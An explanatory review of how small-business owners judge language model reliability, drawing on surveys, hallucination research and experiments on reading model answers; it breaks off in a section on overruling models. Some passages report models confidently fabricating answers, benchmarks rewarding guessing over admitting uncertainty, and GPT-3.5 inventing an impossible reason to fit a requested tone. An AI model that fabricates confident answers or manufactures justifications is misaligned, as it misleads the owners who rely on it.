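# How non-specialist business owners form beliefs about language model reliability

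## What reliability means and why owners have to estimate it

A language model is an AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot, that produces text by predicting what comes next. Small firms use language models to draft letters, summarise contracts, answer customers and look up rules. For each answer, someone has to decide whether to use it as it stands, check it, or stop asking the system that kind of question. A large company can pay engineers to test a system before staff depend on it. In a small firm the owner makes the decision, and has to rely on a belief about how often the system is right instead of test results.

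The owners discussed here run small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), usually defined as firms with fewer than 250 or 500 staff. They decide how their firms use AI, but neither they nor their staff are AI specialists. Most buy finished products. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (OECD, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 SMEs in 12 countries and found that off-the-shelf tools dominated, though the sample was not representative. Firms named lack of time and lack of skills among their obstacles. In the OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce*, 39% of firms that used generative AI and had a skills gap said the AI had helped to fill it. Filling a gap this way makes errors harder to catch, because a firm that uses a language model for bookkeeping in place of a bookkeeper has nobody who would notice a bookkeeping error.

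### Why wrong answers read like right ones

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then train it further to follow instructions and make fewer mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace confident errors to both stages. Spelling, grammar and a polite tone follow patterns that recur constantly, so a model learns them almost perfectly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the training text mentioned the birthday once or never, the model still produces a date, in a sentence as fluent as any other. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains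 no errors.

Later training reduces the problem, but developers score models in a way that encourages guessing. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical one that declines to answer when it does not know. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, the chatbots invented a statistical method, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme.

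*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer's wording reveals about whether it is correct. The researchers put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), once in full and once with a key detail removed, and checked each answer for hedges such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would have missed most of the errors. The questions were hard and the models ran with little or no reasoning time, so the error rates themselves are a poor guide to those of current paid products.

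### Four things people call reliability

Average accuracy is the share of questions in a batch that a model answers correctly. Most published scores are average accuracies, and they depend heavily on which questions are in the batch.

Consistency means getting the right answer every time, even when the question is worded slightly differently. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the same model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

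Newer models do much better than that, though less well than their headline scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four near-identical versions, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The study also calculated how often each model would get all four versions right on four tries apiece, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row, and the same five models averaged 86%. That standard is strict, and the study kept only questions that some model had got wrong in trials, so an owner's everyday requests should fail less often. People working without tools, with one attempt at one version of each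 question, got 91%.

Comparing the two figures suggests that the best models' errors are concentrated on particular questions. If 97% accuracy meant a 3% risk on every question, sixteen straight successes would happen only about 61% of the time (0.97 multiplied by itself sixteen times), and the best models do much better than that. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions where the result varied. Asking twice can expose an answer that varies, but it doesn't help with a question that the model gets wrong every time.

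One good result doesn't prove much. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks from financial services through four models in three set-ups, 72 combinations in all. In 57 of them, the tool got one case entirely right on one run, which is roughly what a buyer sees in a demonstration. Only 32 met a stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats. Where Ahuja could measure them, it also required identical output from identical input, genuine citations and informative confidence ratings. This standard reflects one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, and a corner shop might accept a lower one.

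How evenly a tool performs across tasks is another, separate aspect of reliability. The tools Ahuja tested copied fixed fields out of fund documents without error but averaged 80% when reconciling a closing balance with a list of transactions. One open-weight model scored 93% overall but 32% on reconciliation. Both jobs look like clerical work to an owner. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the models were most accurate on mathematical questions and least accurate on pictures, while the order was reversed for people.

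The last sense, signalling, is whether doubtful answers look doubtful. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed some doubt on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Another language model did the labelling. It did not label the correct answers, so Anthropic's models may simply hedge more in general. When Sadi and colleagues removed a detail needed to answer a question, the models they tested asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Only 6% of the answers the models did give mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption.

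Accuracy can improve without a similar improvement in other parts of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 as agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They scored repeatability, stability under changed wording or conditions, and the match between confidence and success. Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but the combined score for these three measures rose only a little. Many of the models handled simulated technical faults well but had trouble when someone rephrased the instruction.

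### Right on average, and no help with the bad ones

An owner's belief about a model can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the owner's confidence matches how often the model is right. Discrimination is how well the owner can tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Suppose a model drafts 100 customer emails and 90 are right. Anna gives each draft a 90% chance of being right. She is perfectly calibrated, but she has no discrimination, because her estimates don't separate good drafts from bad ones. If she checks 20 drafts, she has to pick them at random, and on average she finds two of the ten bad ones. Ben is certain that 80 of the drafts are right and gives each of the other 20 a 20% chance of being right. He is poorly calibrated, because one of the 80 is wrong and 11 of the 20 are right. But the 20 he doubts include nine of the ten bad drafts,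 so he finds nine by checking those 20.

Psychologists make the same distinction in the study of memory. In the review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a person who believes they got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right, and did, counts as calibrated even if they can't say which pairs they missed. Language models can also have one ability without the other. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' confidence ratings had become better calibrated, but on one of their two benchmarks, a set of general assistant tasks, discrimination had not noticeably improved and had got worse in some of the newest models.

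Discrimination is often scored as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Anna scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and Ben scores 0.89. The hedging in the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected scores 0.56.

### When an answer is good enough to use

Write p for the chance that an answer is right, G for what a correct answer gains the firm, and C for what a wrong one costs if nobody catches it. Unchecked use gains pG on average and loses (1 − p)C, so it pays only when pG exceeds (1 − p)C. Rearranged, that is:

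p > C / (C + G)

If a correct draft of the customer email saves the owner £2 of time, and a draft with the wrong price or delivery date costs £40 to put right, the threshold is 40/42, or about 95%. One bad email cancels the gain from twenty good ones. If the task is suggesting product names, and a good suggestion is also worth £2 but a bad one wastes only 50p of attention, the threshold drops to 20%. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to apply the same rule to models. If an error loses three points and a right answer earns one, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

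Owners can also read the draft before sending it. Suppose a check costs k and catches every error. A wrong draft then costs nothing beyond the check, and the average gain is pG − k. Checking beats sending unread when (1 − p)C exceeds k, that is, when the average loss it prevents is larger than its price. With a check that costs £1, the email works out like this:

| Chance the draft is right | Average result, sent unread | Average result, checked first | Best choice |
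|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −£23.20 | −£0.20 | Write it by hand |
| 90% | −£2.20 | +£0.80 | Check |
| 96% | +£0.32 | +£0.92 | Check |
| 99% | +£1.58 | +£0.98 | Send unread |

If the model is right less than 50% of the time, it is not worth using. Between 50% and 97.5%, the owner should check its output, and above 97.5% checking costs more than it saves. The threshold for sending output unread has risen from about 95% to 97.5% because the owner now has the better option of checking it. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an unattended system. The second row of the table shows that case in pounds.

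The middle band disappears once a check costs more than about £1.90, which is nearly the whole value of the draft. The owner then either sends the draft unread or writes by hand. This is awkward for the firms with skills gaps, because an owner who has to pay a solicitor to check a contract clause may as well have the solicitor write it.

Discrimination is worth money under this rule. Anna's best policy at 90% is to check all 100 emails, for a total gain of £80. Ben checks his twenty doubtful ones, sends the rest and gains £120, even though his estimates are bad. Ahuja measured a similar effect when software, rather than a person like Ben, judged which output was doubtful. When the tool stated no confidence, reviewers had to read all of its output because they had no basis for skipping any. When it had to cite its sources and rate its confidence, the share they had to read fell to 49%, and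 undetected errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups.

Real checks miss some errors, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) accounts for this by making the chance of finding an error grow with the time spent looking. In its worked example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to unwind if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. As long as the error rate stays above that, a sensible worker with a better model spends less time checking and lets through just as many errors as before.

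Lijo also estimates the time lost when a worker misjudges a model's error rate. Over-reliance means using output that somebody should have checked or refused, and under-reliance means refusing, or needlessly rechecking, output that was good enough. With an error-prone model, a worker who believes it errs ten times less often than it does spends about 12 fewer minutes on a task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A worker who believes it errs ten times more often than it does loses about 7 minutes. These estimates are theoretical, supported by one small test that used AI reviewers instead of people. When told that a drafter was ten times more accurate than it was, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

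### What it would take to know

The rule requires the value of p for the specific task. One way to estimate it is to check answers and count the errors. If a run of checked answers contains no errors, the highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of answers in the run. To stop checking emails, the owner needs an error rate below 2.5%, and showing this takes about 120 consecutive drafts checked without finding an error. In Lijo's example, the number is 352. A busy firm might draft 120 emails in a week or two, but 120 quarterly tax returns would take thirty years.

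The count also applies to only one kind of task, because models perform unevenly across tasks, and to only one model. Vendors change models without asking their customers. For example, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected its traffic to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues could score the older model. Hardly any owner will keep such a tally, let alone restart it with every update. Owners still make a rough estimate of p, if only implicitly when they decide to use an answer, and the trust they report in surveys loosely reflects that estimate. They base it on how the answer looks, a few remembered successes and failures, the vendor's claims, other people's stories and the occasional official warning.

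## What surveys show owners believe

Pollsters rarely ask owners how often a language model is right. They ask whether the firm uses AI, what worries the owner about it, and what keeps the firm from using it more. The owner's estimate of p affects all of these answers, but so do how serious a mistake would be, the price of the software and the wording of the question. Most pollsters also ask about "AI" or "generative AI" rather than language models, but the difference is modest because small firms that describe their AI mostly describe chatbots and writing tools.

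### Two surveys of ordinary firms

The best sample is in Lane and Ruggiu's *Generative AI and the SME workforce*, published by the OECD. In late 2024 the polling company Ipsos surveyed more than 5,000 SMEs in Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the UK. It spoke to the person in each firm with the best overview of its technology, often the owner or manager. Lane and Ruggiu describe the data as representative of each country. Their outside support came from a British research council and six government ministries, so none came from software vendors.

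Of these firms, 31% used generative AI, from 24% in Japan to 39% in Germany. Most (86%) had neutral or positive attitudes towards the technology, and only 2% banned it. The 86% is a poor measure of trust because it groups indifferent owners with keen ones. Among firms that did not use generative AI, 57% said it didn't suit their work, 54% had copyright, legal or regulatory worries, 52% worried about what happens to the information they enter, and half said their staff lacked the skills. None of these barriers is about wrong answers. The interviews are also two years old, and models have improved a great deal since.

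Accuracy comes up much more in American data from a year later. For the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026), 6,525 firms with 1 to 499 employees filled in an online questionnaire between 3 September and 14 November 2025. The sample was not random. The Banks found firms through business organisations, past respondents and email lists, then weighted the replies to match census figures on firm size, age, industry, location and the owner's sex and ethnicity. Weighting corrects only for differences the Banks can measure, so if owners who answer survey emails are also more at ease with software, that bias remains. About 81% of respondents chose to answer the optional module of AI questions at the end.

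Of those who answered, 46% used AI, 15% planned to within a year and 33% had no plans to. Accuracy was the challenge users named most often, at 46%. Only 25% of the firms planning to use AI named accuracy. They more often named finding suitable tools (54%) and the time needed for setup and training (37%). Among firms with no plans, 17% gave accuracy as a reason, while 56% said AI did not apply to their business.

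Owners who use AI are the group most worried about its accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust kept the others away. The most likely explanation is that users run into its errors. However, the survey option read "Accuracy (e.g., bias or misinformation)", so it doesn't distinguish an owner annoyed by a slanted answer from one who caught a wrong tax rate, or show how often either problem occurred. Only about 1% of users said AI had lowered the quality of their goods or services, while 39% said it had raised it, so most owners who find accuracy a challenge apparently think they are coping. These figures would not include errors that nobody noticed.

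### Keener firms and interested sponsors

The OECD distributed its 2026 Digital for SMEs (D4SME) survey through companies such as Amazon, Rakuten and Sage, which passed the questionnaire to small firms on their platforms. It received 2,018 replies between late 2025 and early 2026, including 1,376 from Japan and 23 each from Finland and the United States. Most of the published results weight every country equally, so one Finnish reply counts as much as 60 Japanese ones. In this sample, 61% of firms used AI, compared with 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized firms in official statistics for 2025. The OECD attributes most of the difference to the sample, since firms that trade on digital platforms are already comfortable with digital tools.

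Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) draws on another selected group, owners who have taken part in the bank's own small-business programme. It found that 76% used AI and that 93% of those users reported a positive impact. In the OECD's D4SME results, 54% of firms reported at least moderate benefits and another 36% chose "minimal impact" on a graded scale. Together these make 90%, close to the Goldman Sachs figure, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from the different thresholds the pollsters used for a positive result.

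Surveys also differ in what they count as "use". In a report on American small firms, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that 98% used a tool enabled by AI, while 40% used generative AI such as chatbots. The higher number suited the Chamber, a business lobby that was warning at the time that new regulation could hold small firms back. But wording doesn't explain every difference between surveys. In August 2025 the Chamber (2025) put the use of generative AI at 58%, while the Federal Reserve Banks, asking a few weeks later about AI of any kind, including features of ordinary software, got 46%. The narrower question should have given the lower number, so the two organisations probably reached different sorts of firm.

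Sponsors also choose which questions to ask. The Irish Times' *SMEs see artificial intelligence potential but ‘fail to capitalise on new tech’* (2026) describes a study of 400 businesses carried out for Google, which sells AI. More than half felt they were behind their competitors in adopting it, a finding that helps Google's sales whether or not it is true. In the same study, 30% of companies attributed their reluctance to "a fear of making mistakes", ahead of lack of skills (27%) and cost (24%). They could have feared that the AI would be wrong or that the owner would use it badly.

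Surveys of "confidence" usually measure how confident owners feel using AI tools, rather than how reliable they think the tools are. Bluehost's *State Of Small Business AI Confidence 2026* (2026), from a web-hosting company that surveyed 350 American owners, found high confidence among 24% of those who paid for AI tools and 15% of those who used only free ones. Simply Business' *AI use among UK small businesses more than doubles in a year*, from an insurance broker, found that 19% of owners called themselves "very confident" using AI day to day. Both surveys asked owners about their own use of the tools, and an owner can be very confident using a chatbot because she knows it makes mistakes and has a routine for catching them.

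### Why use and worry rose together

The most quoted British figures come from the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), a membership body that lobbies for small firms. *Redefining Intelligence* (Russell and Quist, 2024) reported that 20% of small businesses used AI and 73% had concerns about it, based on a survey of 816 owners in September 2023. In a survey of 904 owners between 11 and 24 November 2025, which the FSB published in 2026, 55% used AI and 92% had concerns (National Technology News, *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn*).

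Owners have adopted AI quickly while growing more worried about it. Part of the rise in worry comes from the growing share of AI users in the sample. In 2023, AI users were already more worried than other firms. For example, 35% of them feared abuse of their intellectual property, compared with 20% of all firms. As users grew from a fifth of the sample to more than half, average concern would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

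A larger share of users in the sample can explain only part of the rise in concern from 73% to 92%. If every user in 2023 had concerns, about 66% of the other firms must have had them too for the total to be 73%. At those rates, a sample with 55% users would have a total of 85%. The FSB found 92%, so at least 7 of the 19 points have some other cause. For intellectual property, the same calculation raises concern from 20% to 27%, while the FSB's later figure was 39%.

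The survey's answer options may also have changed between 2023 and 2025. The concerns that Russell and Quist list include lack of skills, security, deepfakes and the greater resources of large firms, but not wrong answers. In 2025 "AI producing inaccurate responses" was the top concern at 54%, ahead of security and intellectual property, both at 39%, according to CLH News' *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says*. If the 2023 questionnaire had no such option, it missed owners whose only worry was accuracy. Some owners did have that worry by then, such as the FSB member in health and social care who told Russell and Quist that "hallucinations with AI are concerning". The 2023 total also included people who were worried only that they lacked skills or that bigger firms had more money, which is not really distrust of AI. So the FSB figures can't show that owners came to think AI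 less accurate. Security and intellectual property appear in both years, and both rose, so some of the growth in concern is probably real.

A change in the sample is harder to rule out. In 2023 the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) invited its members by email and social media and weighted the replies to match its membership, not British business as a whole. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the small-business network Enterprise Nation, Simply Business and the British Chambers of Commerce have also measured AI use in Britain. The British Chambers of Commerce data appear in Etheridge and Morais's *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*.

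| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Nation | 1,320 SMEs, May 2026 | Regular use of AI | 21% |
| ONS | Businesses with 0–9 employees, June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 28% |
| Simply Business | Small business owners, 2026 | AI tools | 47% |
| Etheridge and Morais | Nearly 700 firms, early 2026 | AI in some form | Over half |
| National Technology News (FSB data) | 904 owners, November 2025 | AI | 55% |

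The firms that answered the FSB survey used AI at about twice the rate of the smallest firms in the official count. The speed of the rise in the FSB's figures is still believable, because the ONS figure for businesses with ten or more employees grew by nearly the same multiple, from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. No comparable official series exists for concern, so some of the increase in concern could be due to a shift towards more anxious respondents.

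The remaining explanations are experience and warnings. Rabanser and colleagues found that models became considerably more accurate over the period, but an owner who uses a better model far more often can still see more errors. Ten questions at a 10% error rate produce one wrong answer, and 200 questions at 3% produce six. News stories and official warnings reach owners whether or not they use AI, so they should worry users and non-users alike. The Federal Reserve Banks found that owners who use AI worry about accuracy nearly twice as often as those who plan to use it, which fits experience better. However, owners who have started using AI may also read more about it, so separating the two explanations would require asking owners whether they had personally caught a mistake.

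Owners may also have moved on to riskier work. Someone who used to ask for slogans and now asks for price quotes has good reason to worry more about the same model. The change in who uses AI and the longer list of worries together probably explain a good part of the rise the FSB found, and experience of errors probably explains the next largest part. The evidence that warnings contributed is the weakest.

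### Owners' own reasons

*AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) draws on more than 8,500 written answers to an open question in the autumn 2024 Small Business Credit Survey. The Federal Reserve Banks asked whether the business was using or planning to use AI and, if so, which tools and for what purpose. About 40% were using it or planning to, just over half were doing neither, and the researchers could not classify the remaining tenth or so. The question did not mention trust, so the owners who wrote about errors did so unprompted. Their comments can't be used to estimate what percentage of owners share their views, but they include reasons that tick-box answers would leave out.

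Owners judged AI separately for each task. A grant writer found it good at changing the tone of a text but "fairly useless" at checking for errors. The owner of a precision machine shop, whose parts have to be perfect, thought AI too unpredictable for the main work but helpful with simpler jobs. Some respondents used chatbots instead of a search engine for legal or tax questions because they found the answers better and easier to understand. Another, who also used AI for research, wrote that the information "must always be confirmed" because it was frequently incorrect.

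In health care, some practices refused to let AI near patients' records, while others used it to read X-rays. One respondent explained that doctors there could use AI instead of a radiologist because its database was "much larger than a single person's experience". This reason for expecting accuracy does not draw on any record of how often the readings were right. Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues could not tell how many owners had tested AI before forming a view and how many knew little about it, but they suspect there were some of each.

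Many owners avoided AI for reasons unrelated to reliability. Some said customers wanted a person, others worried about confidential data, and one restaurant owner wrote, "We make cheeseburgers." Other owners used AI without choosing to, because their bookkeeping or design software now included it. Whether an owner uses AI is therefore weak evidence of whether they trust it.

Firms' use of AI is similarly uneven across tasks. In the Federal Reserve Banks' 2025 survey, 83% of AI users used it to write or help with marketing, 38% for administrative functions, 29% for customer service and 21% to automate processes. An owner can read a marketing post in a minute and a bad one does little harm, whereas an automated process may run for weeks before anyone checks it. Distrust could explain this ranking, but so could setup time, since a chatbot can draft a post on the first day but must be set up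 before it can run a process. Believing an answer, acting on it without checking and handing over the whole job also require very different amounts of trust. A single percentage for "trust in AI" is a poor measure of any of these unless the survey names the job and the decision.

### Worried owners who use it anyway

The British government's *AI Adoption Research* found that businesses had concerns about data security and the accuracy of AI output, but that for most of them these concerns neither prevented nor delayed using it. The concerns could be minor, or owners could equally be checking the output. As in the earlier email example, an owner can doubt the model and still use it every day, provided someone reads the drafts. Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues quote several owners who do this. The grant writer never uses AI's wording as it stands, and another firm still needs a writer to review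 the copy.

It is less clear how common such habits are. In the OECD's survey of late 2024, a third or fewer of the SMEs using generative AI had trained their staff, set internal guidelines or looked into the legal issues. A sole trader can check her own drafts without written guidelines, but in a firm with twenty staff the owner's caution does little good if the others don't know about it. Worry may have more effect on which jobs owners give to AI. CyberSmart's *AI Essentials* (2026), a security company's commentary on the FSB's findings, suggests that uncertainty may be keeping small firms to low-risk drafting and administration. The FSB used the figures to argue for published information about each model, among other measures.

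Owners' accounts of how they check answers also deserve some caution, since few people like to admit that they sent one out unread. Records of how long a draft stayed open, or whether anyone edited it before it went out, would be better evidence, but a questionnaire can't collect them.

### The missing comparison

None of these surveys measured how often the owners' tools were right, so they can't show whether owners trust AI too much or too little. For example, an owner who trusts AI too little and one who trusts it too much could both tick "accuracy" as a challenge. The first might believe that a third of the answers she gets are wrong when the true figure is 3%, and turn down work the model would have done well. The second might believe that 1% are wrong when the true figure is 5%, and send out errors.

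A proper test would have each owner estimate how many of the firm's last 50 AI answers were right, and then have an expert mark them. The result for any one firm would be rough: if 45 of the 50 were right, the tool's true accuracy on that firm's work could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. With 200 owners, the average would be accurate to within a percentage point or so, enough to show whether owners as a group expect too much or too little. But an expert would have to mark 10,000 answers, which at five minutes each takes more than 800 hours and makes the test much more expensive than a poll.

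Even that design would test only calibration, or whether owners' overall trust matches the model's accuracy. The researchers would have to report the spread as well as the average, because the average might look perfect even if half the owners were far too trusting and half far too suspicious. To measure discrimination, or whether owners can tell right answers from wrong ones, they would have to ask each owner which of the 50 answers they doubted before the expert marked them. The answers would also have to come from the firm's own work, because an owner who has learned to use a chatbot only for jobs it does well may rightly expect 98% accuracy, even if the same model scores 80% on a general test.

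### How far online panels speak for owners

Unlike surveys, experiments can check whether people's beliefs about a model's reliability are accurate, because the researcher already knows which answers are right. But many experiments recruit from online panels of people who sign up for studies, usually for a small payment, and most of these people don't run a business.

Owners have more reason than panel participants to check an answer, because accepting a wrong one may lose them a customer, while a participant may lose only a few pence. But owners are also busier, and nobody is watching to see whether they check. An owner knows her own prices, suppliers and regulars far better than any panel member would, but she may know no more than the average participant about employment law or sales tax. Panel results probably describe her best when she asks about something outside her trade, which is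 also when she is least able to spot a mistake.

The effect of a change usually carries over from a survey panel to business owners better than the overall level does. If half of a panel accepts a wrong answer, there is little reason to expect that exactly half of owners will. If adding a warning makes the panel accept fewer wrong answers, owners will probably accept fewer too, though the size of the effect may differ. For example, a warning might cut acceptance by 12 percentage points among people who can't judge the answer themselves and by 2 points among people who can. If 80% of the panel can't judge the answer, the average drop would be 10 points. Among owners asking about their own trade, perhaps only 20% can't judge it, and the drop would be 4 points.

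Researchers could check this by running the same experiment on owners, who can be recruited through panels. For Enterprise Nation's survey, the research company Strand Partners recruited 1,320 decision-makers in British SMEs, including founders, owners and managing directors, from panels whose members had signed up and then confirmed. It matched the sample to the national mix of region, size and sector. These people may still be more comfortable online than other owners, but they face the decisions in question. Researchers could ask a few hundred of them to judge the same answers as an ordinary panel and measure how much the two groups differ.

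## How people judge a single answer

An owner who asks a chatbot whether to charge sales tax on delivery can check the answer if she already knows the rule. Otherwise she can judge it only by how well it reads, how long it is, how sure it sounds and what reasons it gives.

Confidence, fluency and the ability to explain an answer are fairly good cues for judging people. A new bookkeeper who hesitates and can't say why a figure is right probably doesn't know the job, because most people find it hard to sound knowledgeable about things they don't know. Language models write just as fluently when they are wrong, so their fluency doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

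Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought they could generally spot its errors, especially on subjects they already knew. One participant instead listened for odd phrasing and sometimes thought, "that was a weird way to say it". This only works when errors sound odd. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbot answers over three rounds and recognised fewer errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

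### What readers can tell from the text

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people judge answers from these cues alone. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Few participants had expert knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers asked those who saw trivia questions not to look anything up.

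The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which chatbot users normally don't see. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability of the letter the model chose, relative to the other three. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

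They used one score for calibration and another for discrimination. The calibration score, expected calibration error (ECE), is calculated by sorting the estimates into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and finding the gap in each band, in either direction, between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of estimates in each band. Anna, the perfectly calibrated owner in the email example, has an ECE of zero. Ben was 1.25 points too confident about 80 drafts and 35 points too doubtful about the other 20, so his ECE is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 35 = 8 points, or 0.08.

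The discrimination score is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one. Anna scored 0.5 and Ben scored 0.89.

| Model | Score | Model's internal confidence | Readers, standard explanation | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
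| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Readers of the standard explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. In the email example, where checking 20 drafts at random finds two of the ten bad ones, an owner with these readers' discrimination would find about three by checking the 20 she doubts most. Someone who could see the model's internal confidence would find about five. (These figures assume that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width.)

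The evidence on calibration is less clear. The researchers' university reported that participants consistently overestimated the models (UC Irvine, 2025). They did so by a wide margin on the multiple-choice questions, but on trivia their calibration error was only slightly larger than the model's own. The choice of questions also made overconfidence likely. To cover every level of model confidence, the researchers picked many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who expected 85%, which was about right for trivia in general, would have looked 22 points overconfident.

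These models are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of 2026. Better models would change the calibration result even if readers judged answers the same way. A reader who gives every answer an 85% chance of being right is 30 points too confident in a model that is right 55% of the time, and 10 points too doubtful of one that is right 95% of the time. There is no reason to expect discrimination to improve in the same way. It could even get worse if the remaining errors are the most plausible ones, as the finding in *Plausibility as Failure* suggests.

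### Length, tone and a little knowledge

In a second experiment with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write each explanation as unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and at three lengths. The longest versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the level of certainty, in about nine words. Each question appeared in all nine versions across the group, so a wrong answer could come with "I am sure" and a right one with "I am not sure".

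Readers' confidence closely followed the answer's tone, and was lowest when the answer began "I am not sure" and highest when it began "I am sure". They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and in short ones than in the bare answer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare answer, and the statistical test supported there being no difference.

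One question shows why the extra text helped so little. It asks what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. When the researchers told it to explain why it was unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The model had produced a reason to fit the tone the researchers requested, and a reader who didn't know the physics could easily have believed it.

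Thinking they knew the subject didn't help participants much either. At the end, they estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each subject. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, those who expected to get more than half right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, and the two groups' calibration was practically the same. But the first group had only rated themselves above average among non-specialists, and the typical participant didn't expect to get more than 45% right in any subject. The result is therefore relevant to an owner who has read a few articles about employment law, but it is little evidence of how well a baker would judge an answer about bread.

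### When the wording matches the model's confidence

Since readers respond to tone, a model that sounded unsure when its internal confidence was low ought to help them. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect from their existing ratings, keeping only those where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%. Both gaps narrowed for all three models (last column of the table above). In the email example, an owner with an AUC of 0.69 would find about four of the ten bad drafts instead of three.

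The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same ratings, which makes the result look better than it should. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, readers of GPT-3.5's answers still had an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20, better than with the standard explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their original explanations in a more or less certain tone, gave similar results.

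Matching an answer's tone to the model's confidence works only if developers can get models to word their answers that way and readers understand the words as intended. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions, models' internal probabilities were better calibrated than their hedges, and the percentages models gave when asked for their confidence were the worst calibrated. They also asked up to ten native speakers of each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedge could convey. The average range in English ran from 39% to 61%, so a typical hedge could convey confidence levels about 20 points apart. Italian and Hindi speakers read the least confident phrases as more confident than English speakers did. The groups were small, but the result matters for owners who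 work in a second language.

### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

Participants with multiple-choice questions also had to choose an answer themselves after seeing the model's. They took the model's answer 82% of the time. They got 51% right with GPT-3.5, which got 52% right on its own, and 45% right with PaLM 2, which got 47%. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. That 39% is well below the models' average, so their suspicions had some basis.

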